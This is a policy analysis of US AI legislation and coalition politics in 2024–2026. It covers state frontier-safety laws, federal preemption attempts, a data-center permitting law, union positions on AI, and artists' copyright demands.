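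The Illinois law resembles California's but requires the audits that California dropped. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is complying. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. However, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will compare a company's conduct with the company's own standards, so a company with modest standards could pass easily.

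The House approved the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Reed's *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (2026) reports critics' complaints that it would harm innovation and "pick winners". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits begin a year later.

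The table compares the four bills. California's committee analyses list every registered supporter, so the wider coalition is much easier to see there than in New York or Illinois, where only legislators sponsor bills.

| Bill | Main duties | Safety sponsors | Other supporters | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability and audits; no release at unreasonable risk | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice | Economic Security California Action (co-sponsor), five unions, NOW, ParentsTogether, Hollywood figures | OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors, trade groups, Pelosi, some open-source developers and academics | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
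| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Encode, Secure AI Project | Economic Security California Action (co-sponsor), three labor organizations, parents' and privacy groups, Anthropic | Chamber of Progress and other trade groups | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 after amendment | No formal outside sponsor | Poorly documented | Hochul resisted the stronger version | Hochul signed it in December 2025; due to start in January 2027 |
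| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to SB 53, with annual audits | No formal outside sponsor | OpenAI, Anthropic | Five Republican senators; critics who feared for innovation | Pritzker signed it in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

### Votes, text or publicity

There is little sign that the wider coalition changed legislators' votes. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 to 1, months before SAG-AFTRA or NOW wrote to the governor. The final Senate vote was 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Astral Codex Ten's count differs by one). Opposition grew over the summer even though Wiener had softened the bill. The actors wrote after the legislature had finished, when only Newsom's decision remained, and he vetoed the bill. SEIU had more opportunity to influence legislators because it joined earlier. Its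 support may have reassured some Democrats, but the vote totals can't show that.

The coalition's effect on the text is easier to find, but it was small. Economic Security California Action got CalCompute, and labor organizations got their three seats. Most of the other known changes were responses to companies, trade groups or governors. For example, California's unions supported a version of SB 53 that included audits, but lawmakers removed the audits to placate opponents. Illinois adopted audits with the support of OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. The companies' positions seem to explain this difference better than the strength of the wider coalition, though OpenAI may have changed its mind partly because it expected something worse.

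The four bills don't show that popular support hurts frontier safety legislation. SB 1047 had the most famous supporters, including Jane Fonda, and failed, but it was also the first and strictest of the four, so it would have met the most resistance even without them. The later laws fit Leicht's prediction that frontier rules advance more easily with less public attention, but they also required less of companies.

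The publicity may have had a delayed effect. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of advisers to work on better rules, and the report that followed became the basis for SB 53. He had just disappointed several unions and many of his best-known supporters, which gave him good reason to promise a replacement. He also had other reasons, including the bill's easy passage through the legislature, and nobody has established how much each one mattered.

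Contrary to Barnett and Leicht's fears, the artists and unions didn't turn either California bill into a law about copyright, layoffs or chatbots for teenagers, partly because they had their own bills for those purposes. Industry pressure, not the allies' other goals, weakened the provisions on catastrophic risk. Safety advocates got help without having to rewrite their proposal, but their allies could lose SB 1047 and still gain two new laws on digital replicas.

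## Federal bills to override state AI laws

Congress could override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois with a single law. Preemption bills also let legislators offer one partner in an alliance a separate deal. By early December 2026, Congress had considered several such bills and passed none, but it had passed a law making data centers easier to build.

### The ten-year moratorium

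In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, cites a warning from the National Conference of State Legislatures that states would also lose authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers.

Supporters used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. Provisions in a budget bill must concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republicans could defeat it.

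Opponents of the moratorium had little else in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors later sent their own letter. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed it, as did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group led by Brad Carson. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, campaigned against it on his talk show. Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee highlighted this variety in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, then published a list of ten more.

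On June 29 Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee had passed a law against AI copies of singers' voices the year before. The compromise did not exempt frontier safety laws.

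Cruz was therefore offering parents and performers a separate deal at the safety advocates' expense, and Blackburn accepted it for about a day. Critics objected that companies could use the "burden" clause to attack the laws the deal was supposed to protect. On June 30 Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025) that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with Cruz in the majority and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed.

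The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. Once the compromise had collapsed, Republicans who liked the moratorium had no reason to publicly defend a measure that was going to fail. The outcome depended on the first few Republican votes, and Blackburn's was the most important because she had helped write the compromise. The groups she named probably had the most influence on her decision. Attorneys general, governors and Bannon made it easier for other Republicans to defect by presenting the moratorium as an attack on states' rights or a gift to Big Tech.

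Unions and consumer groups had most of their influence with Democrats, who were going to vote no anyway. Safety organizations lobbied both parties, but it is hard to identify a Republican vote that depended on them. Yet they benefited as much as anyone from the moratorium's defeat, because a five-year moratorium would have threatened SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the vote.

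The opponents did converge, since they all opposed the same provision, but this is much weaker evidence of loyalty. Blackburn rejected the compromise because its protections for children and creators were too weak, so stronger protections might have won her support. Her statement also said that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy, which implies that it could block them afterward. By the summer of 2026, Blackburn also had a federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* counts among the rival proposals.

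### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Center for American Progress pointed out at the time that this route required 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from some Democrats. The leaders dropped the idea in early December.

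President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened in the order to withhold some of the states' broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

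The order also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules on data center infrastructure. It did not ask them to exempt frontier safety laws. As in the June compromise, the administration was trying to satisfy the more popular opponents of AI companies while giving safety advocates nothing.

### The trade in the Great American AI Act

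In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium on state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would put frontier safety duties into federal law and, for three years, override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The sponsors argued in an article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI risks "don't stop at state lines".

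The safety duties would closely follow those in the state laws, including California's $500 million revenue threshold and Illinois's independent audit requirement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI nevertheless thinks the federal version would be considerably stronger. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law sets few requirements for the audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. The federal draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, license auditors, revoke their licenses and set minimum standards. The department could also set a minimum quality for companies' safety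 plans. Bullock says Elon Musk's xAI currently meets California's requirements with a "barebones" plan.

The draft had weaknesses even as a safety law. It would protect whistleblowers who reported illegal conduct but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. CAISI could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor, but the draft didn't clearly require the company to act on the auditor's findings. Trahan's office signaled it might fix both problems.

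In return, states would lose laws that other groups had wanted. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call quotes, the draft would override AB 2013, California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bullock thinks it would override many more laws. Courts often look at what a law does as well as how legislators describe it. California once banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots could count as regulating "development" if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

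The table combines the account from Trahan's office with Bullock's predictions.

| State law | Who has most to lose | What the draft would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety advocates | Replace them with federal duties |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Artists and writers | Override it |
| Part of California's SB 942 on marking AI-generated content | Creators and consumers | Override it |
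| Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material | Parents | Override it |
| Colorado's SB 189, which replaced a law on algorithmic bias | Consumers and civil rights groups | Override it |
| Child safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Parents | Unclear |
| Laws on how people use AI after its release | Unions, consumers and others | Leave most of them in place |

The sponsors described the frontier laws as "federalized" rather than preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the Illinois bill would survive, but the draft made no legal distinction between "federalized" and "preempted". State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own.

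### Who refused, and why

Safety advocates had good reasons to accept the draft. Bullock thinks it contained the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed. He also expects the government to keep improvising, case by case and on doubtful legal authority, until Congress passes a proper law. On June 12, for example, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

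The leading safety groups refused anyway. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, and praised state legislators for "fighting for families and communities". ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The ads at least partly meet the spending test, because a group that cares about frontier safety was paying to protect the states' power to regulate AI in general.

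Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety-focused Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and favored the independent audits. But he opposed the preemption clause, arguing that states had done far more than the draft would to protect children and consumers. He rejected a draft containing much of what his own group wanted, partly because it would leave other people less protected.

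These refusals weren't entirely selfless, since preemption would also have hurt safety advocates. Bullock is more worried about laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more dangerous, than about the laws already in force. The three-year preemption could also become permanent if Congress renewed it. A group interested only in extinction risk could therefore have rejected the draft without caring about artists or children.

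Artists got little explicit help. Carson spoke of families and communities, and Steinhauser of children and consumers. Neither man's published reaction mentioned training data, even though AB 2013, which covers it, was the clearest example of a law the draft would override. The omission may not have mattered, because defending every state law also protected AB 2013, but it would matter in a later negotiation over which state laws to save.

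Unions and consumer groups were harsher. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry and a few trillion-dollar companies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That is accurate if one doesn't count frontier audits as a benefit, and it shows how little some potential allies valued the safety provisions. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the audits would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

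The draft also drew opposition from members of both parties. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The trade group NetChoice disliked the audits, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

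In the reactions the Washington Examiner collected, no safety group or AI laboratory accepted the draft as written. Anthropic accepted only a narrower kind of preemption in its own framework that month, and safety advocates might agree to something similar. Bullock predicts that an "overwhelming majority" of safety advocates would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly overrode only the state frontier laws. He expects the same of child safety advocates and some other opponents.

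Safety advocates could accept that narrower bargain without betraying anyone, because they would be giving up only their own state laws. But they would then have one less reason to defend everyone else's. If Congress gave them a strong federal law in 2027 and considered a separate bill to override state rules on training data in 2028, they would have much less at stake in the second fight. Nobody has yet offered them a trade that would hurt only their allies, and the one they have refused so far would have hurt them too.

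### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, the same six House members introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a "national, risk-based framework". It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

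Separating the safety duties from the rest of the package makes a one-for-one bargain easier to write, since legislators have less reason to interfere with rules on training data or hiring software in a bill about frontier developers. It also removes a possible reason for other groups to help. The June draft included sections on schools, the workforce and research, which gave teachers and unions something to negotiate over, even though their leaders rejected the draft as a whole.

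The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

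### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

The first major law on AI infrastructure after the elections, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines, power plants and solar farms, and narrows environmental reviews. It doesn't set rules for AI models, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, considers it "very much a data center bill" because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building more data centers.

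The BAAJA bill would require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, which addresses one of the public's most common complaints. According to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's authors, estimated that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over a decade, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The bill offers something to people who want lower electricity bills, but it would likely lead to more data centers, against the wishes of people who want fewer.

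AI Now opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) made three objections:

- The bill was a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry.
- It preempted the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have to hold Big Tech accountable.
- It greatly accelerated data center construction in exchange for "token" protections for electricity customers.

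In its second objection, AI Now uses "preempt" more broadly than people do in the debate over state AI laws. Federal environmental reviews let the public comment on a project before an agency approves it, so when Congress narrows those reviews, a town or tribe can lose influence even if its own laws remain in force. The National Congress of American Indians also wanted Congress to reject the bill, because of its effects on Native sovereignty and sacred places.

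The campaign No Dirty Data Center Deal asked people to call their senators and demanded that Congress wait for its newly elected members. *Turn Off the BAAJA AI-Bailout Bulldozer* (Johnson, 2026) urged readers to lobby the Senate in person on November 17 and join a rally at the Capitol for a data center moratorium. The Senate passed the bill two days later by 62 votes to 33. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats voting in favor and most Democrats voting against, and Trump signed it on December 3. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) says the fight "deeply divided Democrats".

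The coalition that had defeated the state-law moratorium did not re-form. Labor groups praised the new law, while the Sierra Club and most other environmental groups had fought it. Blackburn voted to advance the bill on November 16. Josh Hawley, who had also opposed the state-law moratorium, was one of two Republican senators to vote against it.

Safety organizations seem to have stayed out of the fight, which counts as a split because many of their potential allies were trying to stop the bill. They may have seen it as an energy dispute outside their expertise, or they may disagree among themselves about slowing construction in the United States. But the bill mattered a great deal for those who want less computing power available for frontier training, and the safety organizations' silence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two sides share a cause.

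At least one opponent of the law has taken up the safety advocates' cause. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the environmental group Food & Water Watch asks supporters to write to Congress in favor of the bill from Sanders and Casar. Its model letter warns that AI could destroy humanity and also blames the companies for "ruining communities and our environment with dirty AI data centers". Posting a form letter takes little effort, but the ban on superintelligence that the group is asking for would serve safety advocates' goals more than it would protect water supplies.

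The same group is now fighting a follow-up bill, S. 5848, which the Senate passed without objection on December 3. According to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access or other communications services from paying for grid upgrades. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the wording might cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT, though it admits the effect is uncertain. If Earthjustice is right, people worried about their electricity bills could lose much of what they gained from the law within days of its signing. The House is likely to vote on December 8, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority.

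Congress will probably consider preemption again in 2027, on different terms. Democrats will control the new Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects its members to want much stricter AI regulation but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. A strict law will therefore need either two-thirds support in both chambers or Trump's signature, and his administration has wanted preemption since 2025.

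## Labor unions

Labor groups praised the law that will bring power to data centers faster, a year after the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed the industry's proposed moratorium on state AI laws. These positions can be reconciled because AI creates work for some union members and threatens the jobs of others. "There is no single voice for labor," says Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell University, in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026). A safety advocate who wants union support therefore has to work out which unions might support which provisions.

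### Why the building trades want data centers

Electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and other construction workers have gained the most from AI so far. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending fell nearly 8 percent in the year to June.

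Data centers still make up only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). But they matter more to unions than that share suggests. By one industry survey's estimate, about a third of data center construction is unionized, three times the rate for construction in general. Building workers can earn high hourly wages but struggle to find steady work, so they especially welcome very large projects. In Northern Virginia, one local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

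Technology companies have turned this common interest into formal agreements. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3.2 million members. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). In April NABTU signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for their Stargate data center campus in Michigan, where about 700 union tradespeople were soon at work. It also has agreements with Microsoft and Meta.

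In return, the companies get political help. In May, the IBEW urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. In E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, an official of Virginia's building trades asks what unions would be allowed to build if lawmakers gave in to public pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that the unions also repeat the industry's argument that the United States is racing China for AI superiority. That argument should worry safety advocates more than the construction itself, because many of them think racing makes developers careless.

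On September 28, 2026, five construction unions launched the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, insulators and ironworkers. The alliance calls itself the first nationwide partnership of its kind between labor and business (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will spend millions of dollars, starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes the officials will then drop the idea of moratoria.

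The alliance has a difficult job. Its own poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of people had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one. Opinion reversed when data centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue, but that is unsurprising when a project is described by its benefits.

AI companies have in effect made a separate deal with one part of the labor movement, the building trades. These unions get work, and the companies get an ally that can speak for ordinary workers. The unions can still support frontier safety laws. The Iron Workers, who belong to the alliance, endorsed SB 1047, and one of the union's California councils supported SB 53. An annual audit of OpenAI's safety plan won't reduce ironworkers' pay, but a construction ban might cost them a year's wages. Safety advocates can therefore still work with the building trades on audits, but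 they will face well-funded opposition from them if they try to limit computing power.

### Drivers, office workers and teachers

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have more to lose. Their president, Sean O'Brien, is leading a campaign to require a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and driverless trucks. This puts the union in conflict with Tesla, Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the trucking company Aurora. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the point of a robotaxi is "to get rid of the driver" and that this makes the public less safe. The companies answer that human drivers kill and injure too many people to keep them at the wheel once the machines are safer. Aurora's chief executive adds that trucking is dangerous and unhealthy for drivers.

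The companies' argument depends on how safe the vehicles become. Even if driverless trucks proved much safer than human drivers, drivers would still fear losing their jobs, and the Teamsters would still have good reason to want someone in the cab. Their rule would protect jobs in one industry but wouldn't restrict the training of frontier AI models.

The sharpest public disagreement between unions is about data centers. In August 2026, Don Slaiman of the IBEW argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep streaming movies and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in The Guardian that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Turner's objection to what the computers will do is closer to the view of safety advocates who want to restrict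 computing power than the objections of many residents, who oppose a particular site or its water use. However, Turner speaks for office workers, and AI executives have predicted huge losses of white-collar jobs.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is harder to classify. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI, but it has also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and its president, Randi Weingarten, rejected the Great American AI Act. Weingarten appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled his data center bill, but said in the summer that her union didn't support a national moratorium, according to Mills Rodrigo.

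The AFL-CIO has to keep all these unions together. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that at the federation's convention in June, leaders of its 65 affiliated unions called for significant AI regulation but also saw opportunities for members to build data centers. Mills Rodrigo criticizes the federation's leaders for missing the chance to turn local anger about data centers into a wider campaign against AI. He is right that they missed it, but taking it would have meant fighting some of their most powerful affiliates. They have put more effort into regulating how employers use AI, which most unions can support.

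### The No Robo Bosses Act

An *automated decision system* is software that produces a simple result, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. Employers use them to rank job applicants, set work schedules and flag people for discipline. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis from April 2026 describes a contractor whose manager failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. The system classed him as a former employee, and each automatic order triggered another until someone escorted him from the building. He lost three weeks' pay. This didn't require advanced AI, which is fairly typical of the problems unions want to fix.

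State Senator Jerry McNerney's first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in writing about any system that affected them and to keep a list of every system in use. It passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17 in September 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13. In the veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analysis, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" covering "even the most innocuous tools". He also disliked the bill's limits on using customer ratings because he thought the ratings could help employers reward good workers.

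Newsom had signed SB 53 the month before. In 2024 he had signed the performers' bills and vetoed the safety advocates' bill, and in 2025 he did roughly the reverse. The California Federation of Labor Unions had backed SB 53 and sponsored SB 7, so it helped safety advocates win and then lost its own bill, though there is no sign that anyone planned this outcome.

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. He dropped the limits on customer ratings and the duty to give notice before using a system. In April he also agreed to require employers to investigate a system's output only if they "primarily" relied on it, rather than whenever it assisted a decision. An employer can probably avoid that duty by treating the software's score as one factor among several. The bill passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

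### What California enacted in 2026

Newsom signed SB 947 and three other workplace bills on September 30, 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes them. The table compares the final laws with earlier versions of the unions' proposals.

| Subject | Earlier proposal | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline and firing | SB 7: notice of every system affecting workers, and a right to appeal its decisions | SB 947: no firing or discipline by software alone; a human must corroborate a decision based mainly on software |
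| Layoffs caused by AI | SB 951: a separate notice 90 days ahead | SB 951: extra information about AI in the notices that employers already send before mass layoffs |
| Monitoring off duty | AB 1331: no surveillance in off-duty areas, including workers' homes and cars | AB 1331: a general ban on surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| Emotions and brain data | AB 1883: also barred tools that infer a worker's legally protected status | AB 1883: restricts tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system |

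SB 947 also lets workers find out whether AI played a part in firing or disciplining them and ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Two other proposals that unions supported, a general duty to tell workers about AI tools and limits on the use of their data, failed in an Assembly committee.

SB 951 lost its separate notice, but legislators strengthened another part of the bill in response to an opponent's complaint. The bill originally covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, pointed out that employers in New York had filed more than 160 layoff notices since that state passed a similar law, and had attributed none solely to AI. Legislators then added layoffs that AI substantially causes. The resulting figures may still mislead, because employers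 choose which cause to report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) analysis cites a survey in which 59 percent of hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

Unions also won several narrower laws that month. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and another that gives customers a human representative within 15 minutes of asking for one. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, welcomed the workplace laws as a victory over "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

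The registered opponents of SB 947 and SB 951 were mostly employers and their associations, including grocers, hospitals, farmers, cities and Uber. Technology trade groups also opposed the bills, but no frontier AI developer did so in its own name. The bills regulate AI companies' customers much more than the companies themselves, which helps explain how the building trades could work with OpenAI while California's State Building and Construction Trades Council backed both bills.

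*California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) describes the year's AI legislation as restrictions on particular sectors instead of broad regulation of the technology. One of the bills did address a catastrophic risk. It requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom signed it on the same day as the workplace bills and announced them together, but that doesn't show that unions and AI safety advocates have converged.

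### Whether safety organizations returned the favor

Several unions have endorsed frontier safety bills, but California's records contain little sign that safety organizations have backed the unions' bills in return. The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis from June 2026 lists 31 supporters, including unions, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy and Tech Oversight California, but no organization known mainly for its work on catastrophic risk. The 28 supporters of SB 951 don't include one either. None of SB 53's three sponsors appears on either list, though the labor federation had supported their bill the year before.

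These lists are imperfect evidence. Another committee's list for SB 947, from June 23, includes only five supporters and omits the labor federation, which sponsored the bill. A safety organization could also have registered during the summer, called legislators privately or offered help that the unions declined. Reports of lobbying expenses would measure effort better. The record for SB 7 is less detailed because the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the bill's supporters as labor organizations and advocacy groups.

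Lack of money is a good reason for safety organizations not to have campaigned for the workplace bills, but a weaker reason for not sending a letter of support. Even the Flasher Barricade Association registered a position on SB 951, opposing it as it had SB 1047. Safety organizations may have thought the workplace bills did nothing about their problem. That is mostly true, but the labor federation supported SB 53 even though it did nothing about automated firing.

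In Washington, safety organizations have been more useful to unions. Encode and ARI opposed the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which could have stopped California from enforcing SB 947. But the two groups were also protecting state laws on frontier AI.

The two sides also use some of the same words to mean different things. The AFL-CIO calls its proposals to protect jobs and rights "AI Safety Guardrails" in *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. California unions wrote in their letter supporting SB 951 that AI "poses an existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society". They meant mass unemployment, and were asking for better layoff notices.

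Still, the mention of government revenue is close to the argument that job losses could lead to gradual disempowerment. SB 951 directs a state agency to study AI's effect on hiring and the workforce. Safety advocates who worry about gradual disempowerment need that kind of information, even from imperfect notices, so they had a reason to support the bill. They might also have had a reason to support AB 2575, which the nurses' union backed. National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would stop AI developers from escaping responsibility for harm by blaming the health worker who used their product. Some safety advocates also want developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause.

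## Artists, performers and copyright campaigns

Illustrators, authors and musicians share many of the performers' complaints about AI companies, but most have no large union like SAG-AFTRA to make their case. In early December 2022, AI-generated images began to appear on the homepage of ArtStation, where professional artists in film and video games show their portfolios. One user, Alexander Nanitchkov, made a picture of a crossed-out "AI" logo with a slogan against such images. So many artists posted copies that they looked likely to fill the homepage, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* (2022). Epic Games, which owns ArtStation, replied that the site's guidelines didn't prohibit AI tools.

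The protest had no formal leadership and spread as people copied it, but artists soon began to organize. The Mary Sue describes them canceling paid memberships and gathering on the chat service Discord, and by the end of the month a few were reportedly trying to hire a lobbyist. Several others, including the illustrator Sarah Andersen, are suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator. By August 29, 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138 copyright suits against AI companies. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design films and games, has co-sponsored a California bill with SAG-AFTRA.

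### What creators want, and what it would change

Creators have made three main demands. They want AI companies to ask permission and pay before training on their work, to disclose what they trained on, and to let people control their *digital replicas*, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance.

Permission has to come before training because the finished model doesn't keep each novel or drawing in a separate file that someone could delete. A model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers as it processes examples. If a company loses the right to use a book, it can block the model from reproducing passages, but to reliably remove the book's influence it would have to train a new model without the book.

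Disclosure rules don't change how a company trains its models, though they require it to keep better records. Rules about replicas mostly affect finished products. A voice-cloning tool can imitate an actor from a short recording supplied by a user, even if the developer never trained on the actor's films. Performers could therefore win full control over training data and still find imitations of themselves online.

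| Demand | What a developer would have to do | Possible effect on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and payment | Buy licenses, or leave works out before training | More expensive data; perhaps slower progress, fewer competitors, or less material for safety research |
| Disclosure | Record and publish what went into training | Outsiders could look for dangerous material, if the records were detailed enough |
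| Control over replicas | Check for permission, block some outputs, remove imitations | Fewer impersonation scams; almost no effect on what frontier models can do |

Disclosure of training data looks like the best common ground between artists and AI safety researchers. An illustrator wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing, and a safety researcher may want to know whether it was trained on detailed papers about pathogens. But a law could easily satisfy one and be useless to the other, because the illustrator needs a searchable list of works and the researcher needs to know about a few hazardous subjects.

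### Control over digital replicas
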